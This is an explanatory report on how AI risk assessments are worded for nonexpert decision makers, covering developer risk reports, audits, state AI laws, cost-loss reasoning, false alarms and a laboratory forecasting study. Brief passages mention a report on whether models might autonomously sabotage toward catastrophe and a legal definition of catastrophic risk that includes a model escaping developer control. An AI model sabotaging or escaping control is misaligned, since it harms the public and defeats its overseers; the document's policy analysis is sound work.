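# How to communicate AI risk judgements to nonexpert decision makers: certainty, probability and credibility after false alarms

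## AI risk assessments and the people who act on them

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the system's safeguards work. Developers of the most capable systems, called frontier models, now publish these assessments when they release a model, and outside specialists review some of them. Most of the people who must act on an assessment are nonexpert decision makers, meaning they cannot verify the analysis behind it. A state senator, a hospital's purchasing manager or a company director, for example, has neither the test data nor the training to redo the analysis.

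A warning about AI risk can be an instruction, a percentage or a phrase such as "low risk", and the choice affects what a nonexpert decision maker must work out before acting. The wording also matters afterwards, because many warnings about rare events are not followed by the event, and the decision maker must then decide how much attention the next one deserves.

### Who writes the assessments

Developers write most AI risk assessments. The most common kind is the system card, or model card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe the model, its tests and its safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, which make a detailed argument about one kind of danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, might act on their own towards harmful ends and so contribute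 to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk as very low, though not zero. This kind of rating is a verbal level, a word or phrase that stands for a degree of risk.

Two groups reviewed that report before publication, one inside Anthropic and the other METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both endorsed the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. Both also saw evidence that the published report leaves out, so outsiders can read their verdicts but can't see everything that persuaded them. The report came out in late October 2025 but described the risks as they stood that summer, mostly for Claude Opus 4, with only limited discussion of later models.

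METR's review is an example of outside evaluation, in which a third party tests a model or examines the developer's case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information. When developers do give evaluators private access, it is usually under one-off contracts that let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish. An audit, as the paper uses the word, is more demanding. The auditor has deep access to confidential material, verifies the company's safety and security claims, and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards.

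They also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far to rely on an audit's conclusions. At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so even readers of the best audits available must take much of what the company says on trust. The scale measures confidence in the audit, not how dangerous the model is.

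### Who reads them, and what they can decide

Legislators get assessments second-hand, usually through testimony, and decide what to permit or require for a whole class of systems. When the Illinois Senate considered a frontier AI bill in May 2026, a witness from Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours regulation, cited the developers' own safety evaluations. He testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) does not report him estimating the probability that anyone would use a model that way. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5.

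Regulators can question a developer's filing, seek penalties and, where a statute allows it, restrict a use. Boards of directors decide whether their company releases a model, delays it or withdraws it. Customers decide whether to buy a system, which of their files and machines it may access, and when to take it out of use. Taking a system out of use resembles an evacuation because it causes disruption whether or not the system would have failed. A hospital that switches off an AI agent running its appointments, for example, must move the work to people at short notice.

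These readers do not all see the same text. Brundage and colleagues recommend full audit reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Withholding details is reasonable because they can expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but it leaves customers and the public with the least explanation.

### One finding in four forms

In a hypothetical case, a state benefits office plans to give an AI agent access to its live records. An evaluator tests the agent and concludes that it has about a 3 in 100 chance of deleting or exposing the records of more than 10,000 people within a year. The evaluator could report this in any of four ways.

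| Form | Wording | What the office still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Do not give the agent access to live records." | Nothing, unless it wants to know why |
| Probability forecast | "We put the chance that the agent deletes or exposes more than 10,000 people's records within 12 months at about 3%." | Whether 3% is too much |
| Verbal level | "The risk of a serious loss of records is low." | How likely "low" is, and whether that is too much |
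| Combination | "We put the chance of such a loss within 12 months at about 3%. Because the damage would be hard to repair, we advise a three-month trial on copies first." | Whether it agrees with the evaluator's weighing |

In a recommendation, the evaluator tells the reader what to do but not how likely the harm is. A recommendation is unequivocal if, like the one in the table, it includes no statement of doubt about the case in hand. The reader can use it quickly, but the evaluator has to weigh the harm of a data loss against the cost of delay, and may be badly placed to do so because the benefits office knows far more about the cost of delay. In a probability forecast, the evaluator gives the chance of harm as a number or a range and leaves that weighing to the reader, who can compare the number with the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would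 prevent.

The verbal level gives the reader neither a number nor advice. For example, a 1951 US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the founder of American intelligence analysis, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had had in mind. Their answers, as retold in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, ranged from 1:4 to 4:1 (a 20% to 80% chance). Even the people who had approved the wording differed that much, so readers had little hope of working out what probability it meant.

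American intelligence agencies made a serious case for using words instead of numbers in a 2007 estimate on Iraq, explaining that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". An evaluator who has tested one agent for two weeks might feel the same about reporting "3%". The counterargument in Issues in Science and Technology is that readers who aren't told how shaky the evidence is must guess, and they can be wrong in either direction. Giving a range would partly address the worry about false precision.

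Numerical probabilities are also unclear when the event is vague. People have a feel for a 70% chance of rain, but many are unsure whether the figure refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. In the United States, it is the last. To understand the estimate in the table, readers need the threshold of 10,000 people and the 12-month limit as much as the 3%.

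### After the warning

A false alarm is a warning after which no harmful event occurs. A miss is a harmful event that occurs without a warning or after a reassurance. Both are mistaken forecasts, meaning that the action the forecast implied was, in hindsight, the worse choice.

These labels fit recommendations better than probabilities. If the evaluator told the office to keep the agent away from live records, and a similar office elsewhere ran it for a year without trouble, the advice looks like a false alarm. If the evaluator instead gave a 3% chance of trouble, a quiet year was the expected result. One event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Over many forecasts, a reader can test an expert's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. American rain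 forecasts are well calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked foreign-policy experts' predictions for many years and found that the experts were generally overconfident. A customer with a single assessment of a single model can't tell whether the expert who wrote it is well calibrated or overconfident.

Experts who warn of a risk without giving a probability can lose credibility if the event doesn't happen, as bird flu shows. In October 2005, researchers asked public health specialists how likely the H5N1 virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%, which was reason enough for alarm because they expected roughly 15% of those infected to die. Technology experts asked the same question gave higher figures, perhaps because they had noticed how worried the specialists were and inferred a high probability. According to Issues in Science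 and Technology, the press coverage never included the 10% figure. No pandemic came, and anyone who had taken the officials to mean 70% had grounds to call them alarmist.

After false alarms, a decision maker's trust, compliance and view of a source's credibility can easily change separately. Trust is what people say or believe about a source. Compliance is doing what a warning implies. Credibility is the weight a reader gives to the source's next statement. Suppose an evaluator has twice told a hospital to switch off its appointments agent, and both times the engineers found nothing wrong. The manager now tells colleagues that the evaluator is jumpy and unreliable. Despite this loss of trust, she complies with a third warning because she would lose only an hour by switching the agent off, but could lose her job by ignoring a correct warning. A board might instead praise its auditor but release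 a model despite the auditor's warning because a competitor launches next week. A survey of how much people trust a source may therefore be a poor measure of a cry wolf effect, which is a fall in compliance with later warnings caused by earlier false alarms.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states now have laws on frontier AI, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. With each new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card. The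 Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This could happen, for instance, if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

None of these provisions specifies how a developer must express the result. A developer could comply with a percentage, a verbal risk level or a paragraph of argument. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest forecast does not violate the Act merely because it turns out to be wrong.

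From January 1, 2028, these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act, and the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act does not require the auditor to assess how dangerous the model is, so a customer who takes "audited" to mean "safe" has misread the report. Even this narrower audit drew an objection from a representative of TechNet, an industry coalition, who said auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor replied that enough capable firms exist to do the work. Even if that is true, those firms would still lack national standards to follow.

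New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the part third parties played in them. According to Davis Polk, developers must also send the state regulator summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the New York law with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. All of them generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, and Illinois adds outside verification. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help New York State review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

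There is no federal statute on AI risk assessments, but on September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agree to monitor their models, keep an internal team that checks the controls, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both honour it and produce reports that nobody can compare.

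Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered the debate over whether it should override the states. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that one of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. The Illinois audit could depend on which version of the bill passes.

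### Where the evidence comes from

These laws will put more assessments in front of more nonexperts, and research on how to word them is scattered across several fields. Decision theory can be used to calculate when a warning is worth giving even though it will probably prove false, assuming that readers respond to the odds as the theory prescribes. Laboratory experiments test that assumption by giving people repeated warnings and recording what they do. The stakes in these experiments are low, which can improve decisions by removing stress or worsen them by removing motivation. Research on storms, evacuations and air traffic control involves real stakes and can draw on a history of warnings and outcomes that AI evaluators mostly lack. The risk documents show how developers and auditors write, but not how a board member or a customer understood them. The record of AI warnings and what followed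 them is the most directly relevant evidence, but it is short. It is also hard to interpret when somebody heeded the warning, because the precaution may be the reason that nothing happened.

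## When a warning is worth giving, and how often a good one proves false

A warning is worth giving when the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Weather forecasters have worked with this idea since the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule in a few lines. A decision maker can pay a cost C for a precaution or do nothing. If she does nothing and the event happens, she suffers a loss L. When the event has probability p, doing nothing costs her pL on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. She should therefore act when C is smaller than pL, or, dividing both sides by L, when

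p > C / L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose that switching off an AI agent for a day costs 1 unit, that a failure would cost 100, and that an evaluator correctly estimates the chance of failure at 2%. The owner should switch the agent off, because the chance of failure is higher than 1%, the ratio of the precaution's cost to the failure's cost. Over 100 such cases, the precaution costs 100 units in total, while doing nothing costs 200 on average because about two of the agents fail. The evaluator is right to warn every time, even though about 98 of her 100 warnings are false alarms.

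Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same calculation to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' run up the hill at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), a ratio of 0.1. The boy should then cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his cries could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% had been false, which was too soon at these prices.

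L is only the part of the loss that the precaution prevents, so if switching off the agent would avert half the damage, the ratio in the example doubles to 2% and the precaution only breaks even. The rule also treats the decision maker as indifferent between a certain loss of 2 and a 2% chance of losing 100. Richardson points out this limitation, which matters most for the worst harms. A company that a single failure would bankrupt can't rely on losses averaging out over time, so it has good reason to act at a lower probability than C/L.

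### Why one recommendation cannot suit every reader

An evaluator puts the chance of a serious failure in an AI system at 20%. Running appointments by hand for a week would cost a hospital a twentieth as much as a failure, so its ratio is 0.05 and it should switch the system off. Stopping would cost a small research group half as much as a failure, so its ratio is 0.5 and it should keep using the system. Giving both the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them, but both can use the 20% estimate.

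Measured ratios do differ this much between trades. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He also shows how much users gained from forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. A single yes/no forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it. Probabilities from many model runs helped a much wider range of users.

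Some of that gain came from the extra model runs, not the format. But Richardson also converted the probabilities into yes/no forecasts by fixing one threshold for all users, and each converted version helped fewer users than the probabilities did. Keith and Mason similarly concluded that the usual yes/no format for airport forecasts in Australia loses considerable potential economic value.

The case for probabilities is weak when readers don't know their own ratio of cost to loss. An orchard owner can estimate it from past spending on frost protection and past crop losses. A benefits office deciding whether to let an AI agent into its records can estimate the cost of a three-month delay, but perhaps not the cost of exposing 10,000 people's files. If its ratio could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, a probability of 3% isn't enough for the office to decide, and it may reasonably want the evaluator's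 advice as well.

The ratio also determines which action a customer should take without a warning. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, define the status quo action as the best choice when people know only how often the event happens in the long run. The siren action is the opposite choice, which only a forecast for the specific case can justify. If an AI failure strikes one system in 1,000, a customer with a ratio of 1 in 100 should normally leave the system running, and a warning is a recommendation to take the siren action and stop it.

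### Moving the threshold

An evaluator who gives yes/no warnings has to choose a threshold, the test result at which she warns. If she lowers it, she catches more dangerous systems but also flags more safe ones.

Suppose that one system in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and that a test set to a sensitive threshold flags 95% of the faulty systems and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 systems, it flags 95 of the 100 faulty ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are true. The test's developer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A customer who hears this and then finds that about 98 in 100 alarms are false may conclude that somebody lied, but most alarms are false because sound systems outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

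A stricter threshold might flag 80% of the faulty systems and 1% of the sound ones. The table compares the two thresholds for 100,000 systems, assuming that acting on an alarm costs 1 and prevents the loss.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 999 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Total cost if each miss costs 100 | 5,590 | 3,079 |
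| Total cost if each miss costs 1,000 | 10,090 | 21,079 |

If a miss costs 100, the strict threshold costs less overall. If a miss costs 1,000, the sensitive threshold costs less than half as much as the strict one, even though it produces five times as many false alarms. Either threshold is better than ignoring the test and taking no precautions, which would cost 10,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator has set her threshold badly. Anyone judging her also needs to know how many faults she missed and what a miss costs.

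In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) weighed false alarms against prevented losses at Mount Ontake in Japan, which erupted with little warning in 2014 and killed 63 people. Using seismic records, they calculated that closing the summit whenever their model's score was high would have reduced the losses by about 90%, even with 40 false alarms for the one eruption. Closing a hiking trail is cheap, and 40 unnecessary closures would have done little harm compared with 63 deaths.

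That estimate is for one eruption, and Ardid and colleagues assumed that the authorities would have acted on every alert. They also acknowledge that a forecaster can identify the best threshold only in hindsight. Their model's score is a proxy for the likelihood of an eruption, not a calibrated probability, so an official could not compare it directly with a cost-loss ratio. Scores from AI safety tests have the same limitation, since a model that completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks does not have a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

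Ardid and colleagues also studied Ruapehu in New Zealand, where the only two eruptions in the record were minor and hurt nobody. By the end of the record, precautions would have cost more than doing nothing. They still judge the precautions worthwhile, because either eruption could have come when the ski fields were full. A run of quiet years can make a sound policy look wasteful, and an official who has to defend the budget in one of those years can cite only the calculation.

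The people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects. When the authorities close the volcanic island of Whakaari, tour operators lose revenue, while visitors and guides avoid being killed. In the same way, an AI developer's ratio of precaution cost to avoided loss can differ from everyone else's. If delaying a release costs the developer 1 and a failure would cost society 100, of which the developer would pay only 10, society's ratio is 1% and the developer's is 10%. At a 2% risk of failure, the public would want the delay and the developer would not, even if they agreed about the risk.

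### When the audience stops listening

The calculations above assume that everyone who hears a warning obeys it. Roulston and Smith dropped that assumption and let compliance fall as the share of false alarms rises. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. They also assumed that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common.

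With this audience, warning at almost any probability would prevent few losses, even though that is the ordinary rule when the precaution costs almost nothing. A forecaster who warned at 1% would get 1% compliance and prevent only about 1% of the losses, while one who waited for certainty would hardly ever warn. If the forecaster warns whenever the probability is at least t, the warnings cover a share 1 − t² of the expected losses and a share t of people comply, so the warnings prevent a share t(1 − t²) of the losses. This share is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%, and even then it is only about 38%.

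Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather at a probability threshold of 60%, far higher than the usual cost-loss ratios for severe weather would justify. Public intolerance of false alarms may explain the high threshold. Roulston and Smith calculate a similar threshold of 58%, but the match is weak evidence for this explanation because their figure depends on a compliance curve they chose for its simplicity.

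They then varied how strongly people react to false alarms and how rare confident forecasts are. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising the warning threshold helped most when false alarms put people off only mildly and high-probability forecasts were common. In that case, warning at about 30% instead of 1% cut total costs by more than half. When high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, the saving was below 5%, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never occurred. An AI evaluator whose estimates of catastrophe all fall below 5% is much closer to this second case, and she would never give a warning if she warned only about risks above 58%.

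Raising the threshold also creates a fairness problem. A reader who would have complied with a warning at 5%, and for whom complying was worthwhile, now gets no warning because other people are tired of false alarms. And the whole result depends on the compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. They add that people watch what their neighbours do, so the curve may not describe any individual's attitude.

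They conclude that forecasters should give probabilities and leave the decision to others. A forecaster who says only "act" has guessed the audience's costs and its tolerance for false alarms, usually without saying so. It is less clear whether giving probabilities would keep the audience's patience. In the online story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. He correctly protests that he never said there was a wolf, but this doesn't help him.

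### How quickly a source should lose credibility

The villagers in the parable reason badly, but false alarms are some evidence about their source. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much that evidence should change a listener's belief. The calculations here use invented numbers to illustrate what a careful listener should conclude, and are not a finding about how people react.

Suppose an evaluator warns of a 10% risk each time she assesses a system. A listener initially thinks it equally likely that she is right and that she is exaggerating a true risk of 2%. The chance that a system causes no harm is 90% if she is right and 98% if she is exaggerating, so each harmless outcome multiplies his odds that she is exaggerating by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. After about 27 harmless outcomes in a row, those odds reach 10 to 1. One real failure would multiply them by 0.02/0.10, or one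 fifth, which would cancel the effect of about 19 harmless outcomes.

Now suppose she says "this system will fail". The listener thinks she is equally likely to be a good source, whose flat predictions are right 95% of the time, or a poor one, whose flat predictions are right 50% of the time. If the system doesn't fail, her prediction was wrong, which is ten times as likely with a poor source as with a good one. That single false alarm takes him from even odds to 10 to 1 against her being a good source. Each correct prediction would improve her odds by a factor of only 1.9, so she would need about four of them to return to even odds.

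The flat prediction is so fragile because it claims near certainty, not because it leaves out the number. If the evaluator had said "90%" and the listener suspected 50%, one false alarm would give odds of 5 to 1 against her, and two would give 25 to 1. A recommendation such as "switch it off" need not claim near certainty, since at a ratio of 1% it is sound advice even when the risk is only 2%. It can still damage her credibility if the listener takes it as a prediction. She can protect herself by stating beforehand how many of her recommendations she expects to prove unnecessary.

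For the smallest risks, experience tells the listener very little. If the evaluator says 2% and the listener suspects 0.4%, he needs about 142 quiet outcomes to move from even odds to 10 to 1 that she exaggerates. No hospital will see that many comparable assessments from one evaluator, and she may not be able to put a sound number on a harm that has never happened. The count also excludes every case in which somebody heeded the warning. The listener's judgement of the evaluator therefore depends mostly on what he believed at the outset. If he starts at 3 to 1 that she exaggerates, perhaps because she sells safety services, he reaches 10 to 1 after about 14 quiet outcomes when she says 10% and he suspects 2%.

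The economic models in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describe a speaker who knows that the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by conduct. The speaker benefits from building a reputation for accuracy and, in some situations, from later using that reputation to mislead the listener. A long record of accurate statements about small matters is therefore imperfect protection against being misled about a very large one, such as whether to withdraw a company's most profitable model.

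Uncertain information makes a dishonest speaker harder to catch. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that when even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out. The 27 quiet outcomes raise the same problem, because a low stated probability protects a dishonest evaluator from being written off after one false alarm as well as it protects an honest one.

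### What a speaker with a stake can credibly say

Developers write most AI risk assessments, and they care what the reader does next. How far the reader can believe them depends partly on the kind of message. *Signaling Games* (2007) compares three kinds: a job applicant's diplomas, which she may choose not to show but is unlikely to have forged; a celebrity's endorsement, which costs money and puts a reputation at stake; and a friend's message, which is almost free to send and could contain any claim. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and cannot be checked. A developer's statement that its confidential tests found low risk is close to cheap talk for a reader who cannot see the tests.

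Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled cheap talk, in which a speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the listener's response affects them both. They proved that when the two want somewhat different actions, the speaker will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests, the more the speaker can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected an error in the proof without changing the theorem.

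For example, suppose an AI system's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a regulator wants restrictions that match it on the same scale. An evaluator knows the danger, but she is more cautious and wants restrictions 0.1 higher. If the regulator believed exact reports, she would report 0.4 whenever she found 0.3. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, the evaluator would add more to compensate, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the exact figure.

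Two broad messages can still be credible, "lower" and "higher". The formula in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) puts the boundary between them at 0.3 here. On hearing "lower", the regulator assumes a danger between 0 and 0.3 and sets restrictions at the midpoint, 0.15. On hearing "higher", he sets them at 0.65. An evaluator who finds exactly 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so she has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 she does better by saying "lower", and above it by saying "higher", so she tells the truth. If she wanted restrictions only 0.05 higher than the regulator did, three messages could be credible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47.

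For a developer that wants restrictions 0.1 *lower* than the regulator does, the dividing line moves to 0.7. Its "low" report then covers everything from 0 to 0.7 and gives the regulator little information, while its "high" report is precise and believable. By the same reasoning, reassurance from a campaign group that always leans towards caution would be worth more than its alarm. Wolitzky notes that if a developer wants approval however dangerous the system is, cheap talk about a yes-or-no choice conveys nothing.

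This is a possible reason for the verbal levels in company reports, but a developer may also write "low" because the evidence is too thin for anything finer, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone. Sobel and Crawford also assumed a listener who knows which way the speaker leans and by how much. A board member who doesn't know may take "low" at face value, or dismiss an honest report entirely. The argument is also a reason to qualify Roulston and Smith's advice to give only probabilities. A weather forecaster seldom cares whether a town grits its roads, but a speaker who does care about the decision can slant a percentage as easily as a recommendation, and the percentage looks more exact.

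Readers can learn more from a speaker with a stake in their decision if they can check the speaker's claims or punish false ones. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. An auditor who can see the raw test results moves a developer's claims towards the verifiable end. The Illinois ban on materially false statements makes some lies punishable, though a prosecutor could disprove "we ran this test" much more easily than "the risk is low".

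A second informed speaker can also help. Wolitzky describes a case in which two speakers both tell the whole truth because, if their reports differ, the listener picks an action that both dislike. A regulator might, for instance, impose a long and costly joint investigation whenever a developer and an outside evaluator disagree. Wolitzky cautions that a suitable action may not exist. A developer would dislike a year's delay, but an evaluator who distrusts the whole industry might welcome it, and would then have good reason to disagree with the developer.

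## A laboratory game comparing recommendations with probabilities

A careful reader can turn a probability into a decision by comparing it with her own costs, but many readers may not manage this, and some may do better with plain advice. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) asked 51 students to decide each night whether an imaginary company should salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost between 2,000 and 10,000. Some students knew only the average error of the temperature forecasts, while others saw the likely error of each night's forecast. The second group made choices with higher expected profits and less risk. A third group also saw the exact chance of freezing, but did not do significantly better than the second.

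These students received no recommendations, so the experiment couldn't show whether telling them to "salt the roads" would have worked as well as giving them the numbers. Bolton and Katok made that comparison in 2018 with a simpler game.

### How the game worked

Each student began each round with 150 tokens. She could take the risk and lose 100 tokens if a loss occurred, or "take the cost" by paying for full protection. Protection cost 75 tokens in half of the groups and 25 in the others. The software then drew the outcome at random and displayed it, whichever choice she had made. A session had 100 rounds and lasted about 45 minutes. At 1,000 tokens to the dollar, students earned $17 on average, including $5 for turning up.

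All the students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50% over the session. At each of the two cost levels, one group got no further information, a second saw the exact probability for each round, a third saw a recommendation to take the risk or accept the cost, and a fourth saw both. Each of the eight groups had 30 students, who stayed in the same group throughout.

The software based its recommendations on the cost-loss rule, so it advised paying when the chance of a loss was above 75% at the high cost, or above 25% at the low cost. A student who followed every recommendation would have made the same choices as one who applied the rule to every probability. If the groups behaved differently, it was probably because of the form of the message.

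For a student who knew only that the chance of loss averaged 50%, the better choice was to take the risk when protection cost 75 and to pay for protection when it cost 25. This was the status quo action, and the siren action was the opposite. Siren forecasts, which called for the siren action, were less common. Bolton and Katok give 0.375 as the average chance of loss when a high-cost student takes the risk as advised. That is halfway between 0 and 0.75, as expected if the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With an even spread, about 25 forecasts in 100 would call for the siren action at either cost.

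The recommendation in each round was unequivocal, but Bolton and Katok told students in the instructions that, although following the advice would earn the most money on average, it "does not guarantee that you will make the most money possible" in any one round. They also warned that a loss could occur after advice to take the risk and might not occur after advice to pay.

### What the students chose

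The table shows how often students took each action in the rounds where it was the better choice given that round's probability.

| | No forecast | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren action, cost 75 (pay) | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Siren action, cost 25 (take the risk) | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Status quo action, cost 75 (take the risk) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
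| Status quo action, cost 25 (pay) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

Probabilities were much better than recommendations at getting students to depart from the status quo. At the high cost, students followed a siren forecast in 88% of choices when it was given as a probability and 62% when it was given as a recommendation. Recommendations were somewhat better at keeping students with the status quo, by 5 points at the high cost and 9 at the low cost. Both differences were statistically significant at both costs.

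The combination came close to the better single format in every row, and Bolton and Katok found no statistically significant shortfall. But with only 30 students per group, they could easily have missed a real shortfall of a few points.

The formats differ less when all rounds count equally. About three quarters of the forecasts favoured the status quo, and the small advantage of recommendations in those rounds roughly offset their large disadvantage with siren forecasts. Overall, students at the high cost chose correctly about 80% of the time with recommendations and 83% with probabilities. At the low cost the figures were 83% and 82%. An evaluator who mostly confirms what her readers would do anyway would gain little from switching to probabilities. The format would matter more if she had to persuade a hospital to switch off a working system, because that case resembles the siren forecasts,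 where the formats differed by 26 points.

Dislike of risk can't explain the pattern. The software's advice assumed a student who cared only about average earnings, so a cautious student might have resisted any recommendation to take the risk. Students followed that recommendation less often than they acted on the equivalent probability when the cost was low (68% against 94%), but more often when the cost was high (86% against 81%).

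### How mistaken forecasts affected compliance

Bolton and Katok suspected a cry wolf effect and looked for it in the 18,000 choices of the 180 students who had received some kind of forecast. For each choice, they counted how many mistaken forecasts the student had already received. Then they estimated how that count changed the odds that the student would take the siren action, meaning the chance of taking it divided by the chance of not taking it. They measured the changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because separate influences can be added on that scale.

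Each earlier mistaken forecast lowered the odds that a student would obey a siren forecast by about 7% (0.070 in log-odds). If the student had recommendations without probabilities, each mistake lowered the odds by about 10% in total (a further 0.040 in log-odds). Mistakes had no clear effect on compliance with status quo forecasts. Bolton and Katok suggest this is because students who lost faith in the forecasts did what they would have done without any, which was usually the status quo action.

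Students also improved with practice. Each round played raised the log-odds of obeying a siren forecast by 0.0248, so the net result depends on how many mistaken forecasts a student saw. If the probabilities were evenly spread, the 75 status quo forecasts in a session had an average 37.5% chance of being mistaken, for about 28 mistakes. The 25 siren forecasts had an average 12.5% chance, for about 3 more. The table combines the effects of 100 rounds and 31.25 mistaken forecasts.

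| Influence on the log-odds of obeying a siren forecast | Probability shown | Recommendation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Practice: 100 × 0.0248 | +2.48 | +2.48 |
| Mistakes, effect on all choices: 31.25 × 0.0161 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Mistakes, extra effect after siren forecasts: 31.25 × −0.0700 | −2.19 | −2.19 |
| Mistakes, further effect without probabilities: 31.25 × −0.0401 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Net change | about +0.8 | about −0.5 |

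A student who began by obeying 70% of siren forecasts would therefore end at about 84% if she saw probabilities and about 60% if she saw only recommendations. The estimate behind the table's second row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without it, the net changes would be about +0.3 and −1.0, so compliance would still rise with probabilities and fall with recommendations alone.

The individual rows are less reliable than the totals because mistakes accumulate over the rounds, making the effect of practice hard to separate from the effect of mistakes. In a fuller version of the analysis, Bolton and Katok found a stronger cry wolf effect when the cost of protection was high. Repeating the sum with those estimates gives about +0.1 with probabilities and −0.7 with recommendations at the high cost, and +1.6 and +0.8 respectively at the low cost. On these estimates, compliance with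 siren forecasts fell over the session only for students who had expensive protection and no probabilities.

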